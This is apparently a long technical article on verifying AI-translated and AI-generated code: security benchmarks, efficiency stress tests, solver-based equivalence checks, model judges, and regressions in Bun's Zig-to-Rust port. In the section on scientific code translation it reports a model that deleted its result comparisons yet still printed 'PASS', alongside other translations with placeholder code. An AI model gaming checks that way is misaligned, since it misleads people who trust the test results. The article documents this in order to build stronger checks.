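Choosing candidates by their functional scores doesn't reliably select safer ones. In CASE-Bench, adding about 118,000 tokens of a project's code to the prompt raised the share of programs that worked from 56.9% to 60.9%. But the share that both worked and were secure fell from 12.6% to 12.1%, so on balance the additional working programs were exploitable.

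### Translations that are correct but slow

Gong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRACE*, tested whether translated code runs efficiently as well as correctly. One task was to translate a C++ function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers using Stein's algorithm, which replaces division with subtraction and bit shifts. CodeLlama's Python version moved a shift out of the loop it belonged in. On small test inputs it took 0.02 seconds, about the same as GPT-4o mini's version. On 2,147,483,647 and 2,147,483,629, it took 11.2 seconds, while GPT-4o mini's version still took 0.02.

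TRACE uses 357 problems from the TransCoder test set, which come with correct versions in C++, Java and Python. Its stress inputs come from a loop:

1. GPT-4o reads the correct programs and writes short Python programs that generate large inputs. It doesn't write the inputs directly, because they can be too long for a model to output.
2. The harness keeps an input only if all three correct programs finish without an error and give the same output.
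3. It ranks the inputs by running time in each language and adds the three ranks, then does the same for memory. It keeps the five inputs that use the most time and another five that use the most memory.
4. It gives GPT-4o two of the most effective generators as examples and requests more demanding ones. The loop stops after five rounds, or earlier if a round adds nothing to the set.

On average, the resulting inputs took 8.9 times as long to run as the original tests and used 3.4 times as much memory.

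Gong and colleagues then tested 28 models, and 23.5% of the correct translations used more than twice the time or memory of the most efficient translation of the same task. They compared each translation with others into the same language, so Python code wasn't penalised for being slower than C++. The rate is probably lower for ordinary code, because they kept only tasks on which correct translations differed in efficiency. The models are also old now.

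Two of the researchers classified 327 inefficient translations by hand.

| Cause | Example | Share of cases | Average time | Median time | Average memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable data structure or library call | A Java hash table becomes a sorted C++ map, with slower lookups | 66.4% | 6.6× | 2.1× | 3.4× |
| Wasteful storage | A C++ whole number becomes a Java BigInteger object | 21.7% | 2.6× | 1.1× | 5.9× |
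| Worse algorithm | Python reverses a string by rebuilding it for every character | 11.9% | 371.6× | 3.2× | 2.5× |

(Times and memory are relative to the best translation of the same task.)

A few extremely slow translations raised the average for worse algorithms far above the median. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how efficient its code was. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 95.5%, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 14B scored higher for speed. Prompts that asked for efficient code or gave examples of it helped only modestly.

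Ordinary tests are still needed alongside stress inputs, because the second step removes any input on which the correct programs disagree, such as one that overflows an integer in C++ but not in Python. A translator can easily mishandle such inputs, so they need separate tests.

Slow code can also be a security vulnerability. One CWEval task is to search a text for something the user supplies. de Moura and colleagues found that code from earlier models searched for the exact characters, while code from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagship models treated them as a *regular expression*, a pattern language in which some patterns take extremely long to match. A search for "cat" gives the same result either way, but an attacker can supply a pattern that keeps the server busy.

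### Logs, access, locks and simultaneous requests

Some differences between programs appear only in their side effects. In the clearest documented case, programs from every model family that de Moura and colleagues tested wrote a user's message into a log without removing line breaks. An attacker can then send a message that contains a line break followed by a forged entry, such as a login that never happened. The function still returns the same value as a secure version. Comparing the logs would expose the fault only if the reference did not have it too. Nearly all the working programs had it, so a second model's program would be a poor reference.

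A harness may also miss a fault because it always runs with the same permissions. Compagna describes an old fault in Home Assistant, a home automation system, which served its error log through a route that skipped the login check. A logged-in user would receive the same log from the faulty and fixed versions, so the tester has to make the request without logging in.

Functions that return the same output can also differ in their network calls and locks. A payment function might send a charge twice but return one receipt. Another function might return the right rows but hold a database lock while it waits for a slow network reply, which would block other users who need that lock.

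A fault in concurrent code may appear only when two requests overlap. Suppose a function reads the number of tickets left, sells one and writes back the new number. If one ticket is left and two requests both read the number before either writes, the function sells that ticket twice. A harness that sends one request at a time never creates this overlap, so the second request fails, as it should. Running parallel code doesn't guarantee that the fault will show, and KernelBench's check missed many of the synchronisation faults that Du and colleagues planted.

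Deliberately hidden behaviour that starts only on a rare input also escapes these checks unless a test happens to use that input.

### Ways to widen the observation boundary

Many of these gaps exist because a particular harness doesn't record enough, and a tester can record more. For example, the tester can log each program's *system calls*, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. This log would show the second payment request.

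Recording system calls slows the program, and the recordings are hard to compare. A Python program opens many files just to start, while a compiled Rust program opens few, so raw lists of calls will differ even when the translation is correct. The tester has to decide which calls matter, and it is usually better to compare the final files and the messages sent. System calls also don't show what a database server does with a query it receives, so BaxBench's harness inspects the files and the database directly, and monitors the program's use of resources.

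Sanitizers can expose memory errors that leave the output unchanged, and some detect undefined behaviour or threads that access the same data without coordination. Their extra checks slow the program, and if its speed halves, a fuzzer with a fixed time limit tries half as many inputs. A sanitizer reports only errors that happen during the run, and it has no information about what each user should be allowed to do. One CASE-Bench task comes from OpenEMR, a medical records system in which any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. This flaw involved no memory error, so only a test that tried the forbidden change could reveal it.

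Time and memory limits make some inefficient programs fail, but the tester has to choose the limits. TRACE's correctness tests allow 180 seconds and 4,096 megabytes, so even the 11-second divisor calculation would pass them. A strict limit can reject good programs on a busy machine, which is why Gong and colleagues average five runs when they measure efficiency. The same applies to memory, including the memory a generated GPU kernel uses.

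A limit used in a test should also be based on a stated requirement. Von Arx and colleagues found that attacks meant to exhaust a server's resources were often spurious, both in BaxBench and in their own tests, because the task descriptions didn't state how much data a program had to handle. They left these attacks out of their main results.

Attack tests cover permissions and hostile inputs, but each application needs its own. Writing the description, functional tests and attack tests by hand took about three hours per BaxBench-style application. With AutoBaxBuilder, the same work takes under two hours of computing, less than $4 in model fees and about 15 minutes of human checking. A manual review of 71 generated attacks found only one unsound. The tests still cover only the kinds of attack their author thought of. For a few weaknesses, no repeatable test can determine whether the code is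 vulnerable, and the *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a model judge for those.

*Static analysis*, in which a tool looks for suspicious patterns in the code without running it, takes less work than attacking the program. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists one benchmark, SafeGenBench, that relies on static analysis and a model judge. Yu and colleagues compared static analysis with their attacks on the 28,984 CASE-Bench programs that had passed the functional tests. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the attacks broke and flagged 27% of those that the attacks did not break. Some of that 27% may have real security holes that the attacks didn't reach.

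## Proof tools and model judges as alternatives to running the code

Running two programs compares them only on the inputs that the harness tries. A solver can instead search every input within set limits. SpotIt uses one to look for a database on which two queries return different results. A language model can also read both programs and judge whether they are equivalent, which is quick but does not prove the answer.

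### How a solver compares two programs

A C function can halve a whole number n in two lines:

`if (n < 0) n = n + 1;`

`return n >> 1;`

The operator >> shifts the bits one place to the right, which on ordinary computers halves the number and rounds down. The first line adjusts negative numbers so that the function rounds towards zero, as C's division does. Suppose a model drops the first line while tidying the function.

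The checking tool treats n as a *symbolic input*, an unknown 32-bit integer, and writes each program's result as a formula. At each "if", it follows both branches and records a *path condition* for each, the condition under which the program takes that branch. For each path, it then uses the solver to look for a value of n that satisfies the condition and makes the programs' results differ.

| Path condition | Reference returns | Candidate returns | Solver's answer |
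|---|---|---|---|
| n < 0 | (n + 1) >> 1 | n >> 1 | n = −3 gives −1 and −2 |
| n ≥ 0 | n >> 1 | n >> 1 | No such n exists |

If the model had written `return n / 2` instead, neither query would have a solution, which would prove the two versions equivalent for all 4.3 billion inputs. Testing every input would also work for a function this small, but the time needed grows with the number of possible inputs, while the solver's time depends mainly on how complicated the formulas are.

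Loops make this harder because each possible number of passes creates a separate path. The tool usually *unrolls* a loop, copying its body a fixed number of times. With a bound of five, it misses any fault that first appears on the sixth pass. Some tools can also check that no input needs more passes than the bound allows. A loop that reverses the digits of a 32-bit number needs at most ten passes, so a bound of ten covers every input, but a loop over a list of any length has no such limit.

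### Bounded checks of model-written code

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) checks a language model's Rust translations of C, C++ and Go programs with Kani, a bounded checker for Rust. Kani can't process the original languages, so VERT makes a second Rust version without using a language model. It compiles the original program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that compilers for many languages can produce, and converts that into Rust by fixed rules. The result is almost unreadable, but it serves as the reference for the model's translation.

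VERT has three stages, each limited to 120 seconds. It tries random inputs, then runs a bounded check, and finally raises the loop bound until it can show that no input needs more iterations. Yang and colleagues tried it on about 1,400 programs, mostly programming contest solutions, using Anthropic's now-obsolete Claude 2. Of the translations, 699 passed the random tests, 585 passed the bounded check and only 43 (3%) passed the last stage. Of the programs that Kani failed to verify, 86% contained an explicit loop over their input.

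Giving the model the counterexamples raised the number of translations that passed the bounded check from 109 to 585, but raised the number that passed random testing only from 644 to 699. A timeout produces no counterexample, so the large gain suggests that the solver was finding real differences that random inputs had missed. A repair loop makes test results weaker evidence, but it doesn't weaken a bounded proof, because the proof covers every input within the bound however the model arrived at the code.

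In *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024), Taneja, Laird and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 149 C loops to process eight numbers at a time. For 125 of the loops, at least one of up to 100 attempts passed random tests. The researchers then checked the code with Alive2, a bounded checker for LLVM's intermediate code, which compilers such as Clang produce on the way to machine code. When Alive2 couldn't decide, they simplified the problem and tried again.

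| Method | Loops checked | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 149 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 alone | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Alive2, after unrolling the loop in C | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Alive2, one array element at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |

Of the 125 rewritten loops that had passed the tests, Alive2 therefore proved 57 (46%), refuted 37 (30%) and left 31 (25%) undecided.

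In one refuted case, the original code read an element of array c only when the matching element of b was zero or negative. GPT-4's version read eight elements of c every time, which can be undefined behaviour in C even if the final outputs match. The difference may be harmless if every caller supplies a complete array c.

The 57 proofs also depend on assumptions. Taneja and colleagues specified that the arrays never overlap, because Alive2 had found counterexamples in which writing to one array changed another. They assumed that the original loop's number of passes was a multiple of the vector width, so the proofs don't cover leftover elements. They also unrolled each new loop only once.

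One of the 149 loops multiplies the elements of an array by 2, 4, 6 and so on. The correct new version starts with the eight multipliers from 2 to 16 and adds 16 to each after every pass. Without that addition, the first eight results would be right and later ones would generally be wrong. A proof that covers only one pass would miss the error, but an ordinary test on sixteen numbers would probably expose it.

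### Timeouts and unsupported features

For LLM-Vectorizer, the success rate is 84% by random testing and 38% by proof. Alive2 could not decide 31 loops, and if all of them were correct, the second figure would be 59%. The gap between 38% and 59% is due to Alive2's limits and doesn't measure how well GPT-4 wrote the code.

Other systems count undecided cases differently. Weiss and colleagues' C-to-Rust fuzzing system accepts a translation if time runs out before the fuzzer finds a difference. VERT rejects a translation if its bounded check runs out of time. SpotIt lets a query keep its earlier pass if it can't analyse the pair. The same correct but complicated program could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in another. Undecided programs may also be wrong more often than the rest, because long, complicated programs are harder to analyse and to translate.

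Researchers sometimes remove unsupported programs before calculating a rate. Yang and colleagues began with 1,893 programs and kept only the roughly three-quarters that their fixed-rule translator could handle. They also tried 14 C programs from real projects that use pointers. Seven translations passed random testing, but only two passed the bounded check.

Later work has the same difficulty. *RustAssure* (2025) uses symbolic execution to compare C with model-written Rust, and lists better support for common third-party libraries as one of the improvements it needs. A survey, *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), calls rigorous verification of all code transformations at scale "a costly and open problem".

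### Proofs that a model writes

A language model can also write the proof for a separate program to check, as Logos does for SQL. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Trivet, a system in which GPT-5.5 writes the proofs and the proof checker Lean checks them. A mistake by the model can waste time, but Lean will reject a false proof as long as the theorem describes the two programs correctly. Trivet therefore generates the theorem without a model and rejects any proof that changes the theorem or leaves a gap.

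This approach can cover any number of loop passes. In one example, the original divides n by a and then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The new version divides n by a × b. To prove them equivalent, the model has to find an *invariant*, a statement that remains true after every pass. If the first division gives 17 and b is 5, the loop runs as follows:

| Subtractions so far | Amount left | Amount left ÷ 5, rounded down | First column + third column |
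|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total in the last column never changes. When the loop stops, the third column is zero, so the number of subtractions must equal the original amount divided by b, rounded down. This argument holds for any number of passes.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 changes to LLVM code, half of them valid. It proved all 74 valid changes and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 valid changes that had a fixed integer size and no loops, but the researchers had chosen half of those 30 because they were hard for Alive2. One of the hard ones was the claim that x ÷ y × y never exceeds x for unsigned 32-bit integers. Trivet proved it in under six minutes, while Alive2 hadn't proved it after two hours. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second per change and Trivet took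 about eight minutes.

These were compiler changes, not model-written translations. Trivet also can't yet handle memory operations or floating-point numbers, and it supports only one simple form of loop, so it couldn't have checked LLM-Vectorizer's array programs.

Letting the model write the theorem as well would be riskier. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) describes a tool that uses a model to translate the source code of Ethereum blockchain software into formulas for a solver. If the model gives an integer the wrong width or omits a branch, the solver may prove a property of the formulas that the real program doesn't have.

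### Proof against a written specification

A proof can also work without a reference program. Someone writes a *specification*, a set of conditions that every result must meet, and a tool checks that the program meets them for all permitted inputs.

Yang and colleagues tried this by hand on five C functions whose translations had passed random testing but timed out in Kani. Using Verus, a proof tool for Rust, they succeeded with three. A seven-line function that checks whether a list is sorted needed six lines of specification, while a 15-line function that turns text into a number needed 92 lines of specification and supporting proof.

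A proof of this kind can succeed for a faulty program if the specification is too weak. For the number-reading function, the printed specification has three conditions:

- If the text is valid and the function returns a number, the number matches the digits.
- If the text is valid and the function returns a number, the number is within the permitted range.
- If the text is invalid, the function returns None.

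A function that always returned None would meet all three conditions, because they never require it to return a number for valid text. The paper omits part of the specification for brevity, and the full version may close this gap. As printed, the specification would accept both a reference that reads "42" correctly and a candidate that returns None for it. Proving that two programs meet the same specification shows that they are equivalent only if the specification allows exactly one result for each input.

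A specification can also be wrong. If it required the averaging function to round down, a proof tool would accept the faulty Python translation and reject a correct one. Checking the C++ reference against the specification would expose this mistake, since the reference averages −3 and −4 to −3 rather than −4. A tester can look for weak conditions by checking whether deliberately faulty programs satisfy them, much as mutation testing does for a set of tests.

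### How well models judge equivalence by reading

*EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, with a yes-or-no question about whether the two programs in each pair were equivalent. The pairs fall into six categories of 400, and half of each category is labelled equivalent, so guessing would score 50%.

| Pairs | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
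| C, with dead or live code removed | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| CUDA, with the calculation reorganised | 63.8% | 53.4% |
| x86-64 assembly, with instructions replaced | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Python, with different algorithms | 89.0% | 68.6% |
| Python, with variables renamed | 96.5% | 78.1% |
| Python, with both changes | 88.5% | 68.5% |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall score, 82.3%. The models tended to call programs equivalent when they looked similar and not equivalent when they looked different. This is a serious weakness in a judge of translations and optimised code, because a correct candidate may look nothing like the reference and a single wrong character can make a candidate incorrect. Asking four of the models to reason step by step hardly helped.

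Some of the published Python scores are unreliable. Kachroo and colleagues overturned 216 labels, all among the 400 pairs labelled "equivalent" in the two categories with different algorithms, so at least 216 of those pairs were not equivalent. A perfect judge would therefore have scored at most about 72% on the pairs that differ only in algorithm. Since o4-mini scored 89%, it must have called at least 67 inequivalent pairs equivalent. The audit didn't cover the C, CUDA or assembly pairs, so it doesn't affect the low scores on those.

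CETBench, a benchmark by Oza and colleagues, tests the effect of small edits. It takes pairs of contest programs and makes up to five changes, such as swapping the two branches of an "if". Each change has a harmless version and one that breaks the program, and the researchers ran the contest's tests to confirm which was which.

Its newest model, GPT-5.1 from November 2025, spotted the difference in 93.0% of pairs that began as identical copies and then received a breaking edit, up from 81.0% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5.1 accepted only 54.8% of the equivalent pairs that used different code and had received harmless edits, down from 71.8% for GPT-4o, so it would reject nearly half of these correct rewrites.

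Some of those rejections may be right, because CETBench treats two programs as equivalent if both passed the contest's tests, and the EquiBench audit shows that such programs can still differ. Oza and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and found many cases in which a model correctly answered "no" but cited a harmless difference in algorithm and missed the planted fault.

GPT-5.1 is a year old, and the EquiBench models are older, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current models. Even if a newer model scored higher, its verdict would not be a proof or a counterexample that someone else could check.

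### Simulated execution

Sometimes the original program can't run because it needs an obsolete computer or software the tester has no licence for. For such cases, Kachroo and colleagues built FEAgent, which uses a language model to predict what each program would do on particular inputs. Their experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

FEAgent first maps each program's functions, branches, data and external effects, and matches the corresponding parts of the two programs. A model then proposes inputs on which the programs might behave differently, such as values just above and below a branch condition. Two model calls then predict the programs' behavior by tracing the code. Each call receives only one program, so neither prediction can be adjusted to match the other. Ordinary code compares the predictions and returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear".

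The researchers could run the programs in their experiments, so they checked FEAgent's disagreements with the existing verdicts.

| Material | Cases examined | Disagreements | Confirmed by running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquiBench Python pairs | 1,200 | 230 | 216 (93.9%) |
| Model-written fixes that passed their tests | 331 | 109 | 94 (86.2%) |

FEAgent's warnings were usually right. Of the 15 unconfirmed warnings about fixes, 14 couldn't be reproduced and one was inconclusive. The experiment doesn't show how often FEAgent missed differences, because the researchers didn't audit the cases where it agreed with the label or the tests. They also didn't test FEAgent without its program map, so it isn't clear how much the map helped.

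If the code can run, a difference predicted by simulation is most useful as a suggestion for an input to try, and running tests in both languages, as MatchFixAgent does, is more direct. If the code can't run, a reviewer can still examine the specific input and two predicted results in a FEAgent warning, but a verdict of "equivalent" is less trustworthy.

### Running the code and adding a model's review

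*More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026) combines execution with a model's review. Its system translates scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing parallel code. It accepts a translation if the program exits normally and doesn't print a failure marker such as "FAIL". If a run times out, the system can reduce large input values and try again, so a program that is too slow at full size may still pass.

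This rule is weak because it relies on the translated program to report its own errors. In one case, a model removed the code that compared the results with known answers but kept the line that prints "PASS".

The researchers therefore had DeepSeek V4 Flash review the results afterwards, using the source code and the program's output. The review covered 999 translations from their own system and an earlier one, LASSI. It rejected 117 translations that the simple rule had accepted, about one in six, which lowered the acceptance rate from 70.1% to 58.4%.

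| Reason for rejection | Translations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder code | 31 | The program only filled its output with zeros |
| Numerical error | 28 | An image filter had errors of up to 255 in each colour channel |
| Checks removed | 25 | The program printed "PASS" without comparing its results |
| Wrong parameters | 12 | The program always used 0.3 when the test supplied 0.001 |
| Other | 21 | One random seed per thread instead of one per element |

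These are a model's judgements, so 117 is an estimate of the number of faults. Shen and colleagues report that the reviewer never accepted a translation that the simple rule had rejected. That isn't strong evidence that the rule raises no false alarms, because the reviewer had instructions to treat any explicit failure message as decisive.

The reviewer also gave a confidence score with each verdict, and only 57 scores were below 0.8. The researchers suggest that people check the verdicts with the lowest scores first, though this would miss any wrong verdicts with high scores.

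Finding many of the faults in the table doesn't require a model. A harness that ran both programs on the same inputs and compared their final numbers within a tolerance would probably catch output full of zeros or an image error of 255. The translating model also couldn't remove the comparison, because it would be outside the candidate program. A model's review would still be useful for faults the comparison misses, such as a program that does all its work on the CPU when it should use the GPU.

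## Case reports of differences between builds, platforms and runs

A harness, a proof tool and a model reviewer each check a program under particular conditions, but the same source code can behave differently with other compiler settings, on another operating system, or on a second run. The best-documented recent examples come from a large translation project in which users found differences after every test had passed.

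### A runtime ported from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a low-level language in which programmers must release memory explicitly. Mistakes in this often caused crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the Zig version had 1,448 files and 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. The job would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account isn't neutral.

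Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and use Bun as an ordinary program would, so the same tests could run on both the original and the port. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite had passed on three operating systems, with no tests skipped or deleted.

| Platform | Assertions | Tests | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13) | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
| macOS 14 | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
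| Windows 2019 | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

The Windows run made 27% fewer assertions than the Linux run, so the three platforms didn't get identical checks. The tests also compared Bun's results with expectations the developers had written down, rather than running the Zig and Rust versions side by side on new inputs, so untested behaviour could change unnoticed.

By July, the developers knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version but no longer did, and had fixed them all. The first stable release of the Rust version came later, on 20 August, but the port already had many users because Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had included it since June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program, which confirmed that it included the port.

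### Four of the regressions

Sumner attributes most of the 19 to code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, and explains four in detail.

The first depended on the build. Developers usually work with a *debug build*, which has extra checks, and give users a faster *release build*. One translated line had this form:

`debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected_index);`

The call to `insert_stale` adds a file to the records that Bun's development server uses to update a web page when its code changes. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so a call inside its brackets runs in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, and the compiler removes it from release builds along with everything inside its brackets. The debug build therefore added the file and checked the result, while the release build did neither. Some React projects then failed with an error when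 a file changed. Running one of those projects on a release build would have exposed the fault, but tests on a debug build could not have. The fix for this kind of fault is to make the call on its own line and put only the comparison inside the macro.

The second regression needed an unusual input, a UTF-16 file that starts with the bytes FF FE and is cut off in the middle of a character. UTF-16 normally uses two bytes for each common character, and a file may begin with FF FE to identify the format. In a file containing FF FE 41 00 42, the bytes 41 00 are the letter A and the final 42 is half a character. The Zig version ignored the leftover byte and returned the text before it. The Rust version used a library function that panics on an odd length, which stopped the whole process. Any such file would have exposed the fault on every platform. Random files would rarely do so, because only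 one in 65,536 starts with FF FE. A tester would do better to remove the last byte of a valid file that starts with those bytes.

The third depended on the size of the project. Bun stores long filenames in a list, and when the list is full it adds overflow blocks. Each block had 2,048 places in the Zig version. The port used a placeholder of 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. The limits Sumner gives fit a first list of 8,192 places followed by 4,095 blocks:

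8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

Some real projects exceeded the lower limit and hit an off-by-one error that the model had copied from the Zig code, where it had been practically unreachable. On macOS and Linux, Bun's Zig builds left out bounds checks, so the old version would have written past the end of the list. Rust keeps bounds checks in release builds, so the new version stopped with an error. A test that stored 300,000 invented filenames would have exposed the lower limit without a huge project.

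The fourth bug affected text on the screen. Bun's developers put markers such as `<r>`, which resets the colour, into message templates. In Zig, the compiler replaces the markers before the program inserts the package name. The Rust function received the finished message, so it also searched the inserted text for markers. When `bun update -i` lists packages, each name is a clickable link, and the code that closes the link ends in a backslash. Because that backslash came just before the final `<r>`, Bun treated the marker as ordinary text and printed its r, so the package oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr". Comparing the output of the Zig and Rust versions in a terminal that shows links would have exposed this. Many programs turn off colours and links when their output goes to a file, so a harness that captures output that way can miss such faults. A simpler test is to print a name that contains `<r>`.

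The developers have since added more varied tests. Sumner reports that fuzzing has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older JavaScript runtime, so Node's tests provide a second set of expected results. In *Bun 1.4*, jarred, ciro and colleagues (2026) report that 1,517 more of these tests now run on every change.

### A test that failed because the program improved

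The port also produced a false alarm. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 tables nested inside one another and required a `RangeError`. The parser calls itself once per level of nesting, and each call uses some of the *stack*, a limited area of memory for unfinished function calls. The Zig version ran out of stack and reported the error, but the Rust version used less stack per call, so it read the whole file and failed the test.

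Rust's compiler marks where a function stops using each variable, so later variables can reuse its stack space. The developers had previously split large Zig functions by hand to save stack space.

Judging by its name, the test was meant to check that Bun reports an error "instead of crashing". A better test would accept either the correct result or a `RangeError`, and reject a crash or a wrong result. Increasing the depth until the new version also fails would work for a while, but the right depth depends on the compiler, the build and the stack size. Removing the test would leave nothing to detect a real crash.

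### Undefined behaviour

A language's rules give no meaning to some operations, such as reading memory that the program has already released. This is called *undefined behaviour*. Compilers may assume that it never happens, so the same program can give different results at different settings. This C function is an example:

`int grows(int x) { return x + 1 > x; }`

If x is 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit signed integer, adding 1 overflows, and the result is undefined in C. On an ordinary PC, when the Clang compiler builds the function without optimisation, the sum wraps around to a negative number and the function returns 0. With `-O2`, Clang assumes that overflow can't happen and makes the function always return 1. If the reference has undefined behaviour on an input, its output for that input can't be used to judge whether the candidate is correct.

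Builds can behave differently even without undefined behaviour. In Rust, adding 100 to an 8-bit 200 by default stops a debug build with an error and gives 44 in a release build. Rust's rules define both outcomes, but a tester still needs to run both builds.

Rust's protection against memory errors is weaker in sections marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for some of the rules. A mistake there can make an ordinary function dangerous to call. On 15 May 2026, the day after the merge, someone opened issue 30719 in Bun's GitHub repository and wrote that the code "fails even the most basic miri checks". wiggels-dev.pages.dev's *99.8% Test Coverage, 0.2% Undefined Behavior* (2026) quotes the issue and gives a simplified program that shows the fault:

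1. The program stores the text "Hello World" in memory.
2. It creates a `PathString`, which keeps the text's address. An unsafe conversion inside labels the text as available for the whole run.
3. It releases the text.
4. It reads the text through the `PathString`, from memory that may now contain something else.

The compiler accepts this because of the false label in step 2. If nothing has reused the memory, the program may still print "Hello World" and pass an output comparison. Miri, Rust's checker for undefined behaviour, reports an error at step 4. Its documentation says that it can run programs and test suites, and that it detects faults including use of released memory, out-of-bounds access and uninitialised data.

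The example proves that safe code could misuse `PathString`, but not that Bun's own code ever did. The developers responded by marking the function that creates a `PathString` as unsafe and documenting that the text must outlive the `PathString`. Changing the types so that the compiler could enforce this would have affected about 70 places in the code, each of which the programmer now has to get right.

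By 17 May the developers had also added a command that runs Miri on selected parts of Bun written purely in Rust. *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), a summary of code changes, lists this command and two fixes for undefined behaviour, one of them in the code that reads UTF-16 files. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which the developers generated with AI four days later, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. The first step in its plan was to correct functions wrongly presented as safe. The audit counted a fault as fixed only if safe code could no longer cause undefined behaviour in a release build, so adding a debug assertion wasn't enough.

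Like a sanitizer, Miri can check only the operations that happen during a run. According to Rust's documentation, it also doesn't support networking and can't establish that a function is safe for every possible caller. Bun relies heavily on networking and on C++ libraries, so Miri can't exercise much of it. Reading the code can find faults that tests miss. Sumner reports that before the merge, a second copy of Claude noticed that a translated function, which had compiled without errors, released a pipe's memory while another library still needed it to finish closing the pipe.

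A translation that avoids unsafe blocks can still trigger undefined behaviour. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that Microsoft researchers found cases where a program written only in safe Rust could do so through Rust's standard library.

### Machines and library versions

A program can depend on its surroundings even when its source code doesn't mention them. *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) includes fixes for two such faults. In the first, connecting to "localhost", the usual name for the program's own machine, failed inside some Docker containers that supported only IPv4, the older form of internet address. This fault would not appear on a developer's laptop that supports both IPv4 and IPv6. In the second, a program connected through a socket file with a relative path, such as `app.sock`, and then changed its working directory. The next connection could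 go to the wrong socket, because the same path now referred to a different file. A test harness that never changes directory would not reveal this.

Some faults also take time to appear. Prisma, a database company, pauses its customers' programs when they are idle and restores them later. After a restore, the older versions of Bun consistently got stuck because their database connections had died. The candidate, the Rust version, recovered in Prisma's tests. A harness that starts both versions afresh for every test would have missed this difference.

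Results can also differ between software versions. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) reports four differences when running the same code on Bun 1.3.14 and 1.4.4. Two stopped the program with an error, but a third was harder to notice. Calling `read()` on a paused stream returns everything waiting in the buffer on 1.3.14, but only one chunk on 1.4.4. A short message that arrives in one chunk therefore gives the same result on both versions, while a longer one is cut off on 1.4.4 unless the program keeps reading.

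Rust Blog's *1.94.1 release* (2026) describes moving a library used by Cargo, Rust's package manager, back to an older version because security certificate checks were failing for some users on some versions of the FreeBSD operating system. Testing only on Linux would not have shown the problem.

To tell a translation fault from a library change, a tester should run both programs in the same *pinned*, or fixed, environment. A lock file can record exact library versions, and a container image can preserve much of the operating system. But the pinned test can hide a real fault if production uses other versions, so the tester should then run the candidate again on every version and platform it has to support.

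### Time zones, languages and clocks

This command prints the date on which computer time conventionally starts:

`TZ=UTC python3 -c "from datetime import date; print(date.fromtimestamp(0))"`

A program that formats Unix timestamp 0 as a local date prints 1970-01-01 when the time zone is UTC. With `TZ=America/New_York`, it prints 1969-12-31, because it was still the previous evening in New York. If the reference always uses UTC and the candidate uses local time, they will match on every input on a server set to UTC. Pinning the time zone to UTC makes the test repeatable but hides this fault. The tester should repeat the comparison with zones on both sides of UTC and include dates on which clocks change.

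A computer's language setting, part of its *locale*, can also affect results. In Java, `"title".toUpperCase()` normally gives `TITLE`, but on a computer set to Turkish it gives `TİTLE`, because Turkish has separate dotted and dotless letters. Python's `"title".upper()` gives `TITLE` under any language setting, so a Java program and its Python translation can match on a computer set to English but differ on one set to Turkish. Java's `toUpperCase(Locale.ROOT)` also ignores the language setting, which is right for internal identifiers but may be wrong for text that a Turkish user will read.

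Times in logs differ on every run, so harnesses often *normalise* them, or convert them to a common form before comparing results. If a harness replaces every timestamp with the word TIME, a candidate that dates every entry 1 January 1970 would pass. It is safer to check that each timestamp falls between the start and end of the run, or to give both programs the same artificial clock and compare the times exactly.

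### Hash order and random numbers

Many languages store sets in a *hash table*, which places each item according to a number calculated from its contents. Python changes that calculation for text each time it starts, so this command can print the names in either order:

`python3 -c "print(list({'ann', 'bob'}))"`

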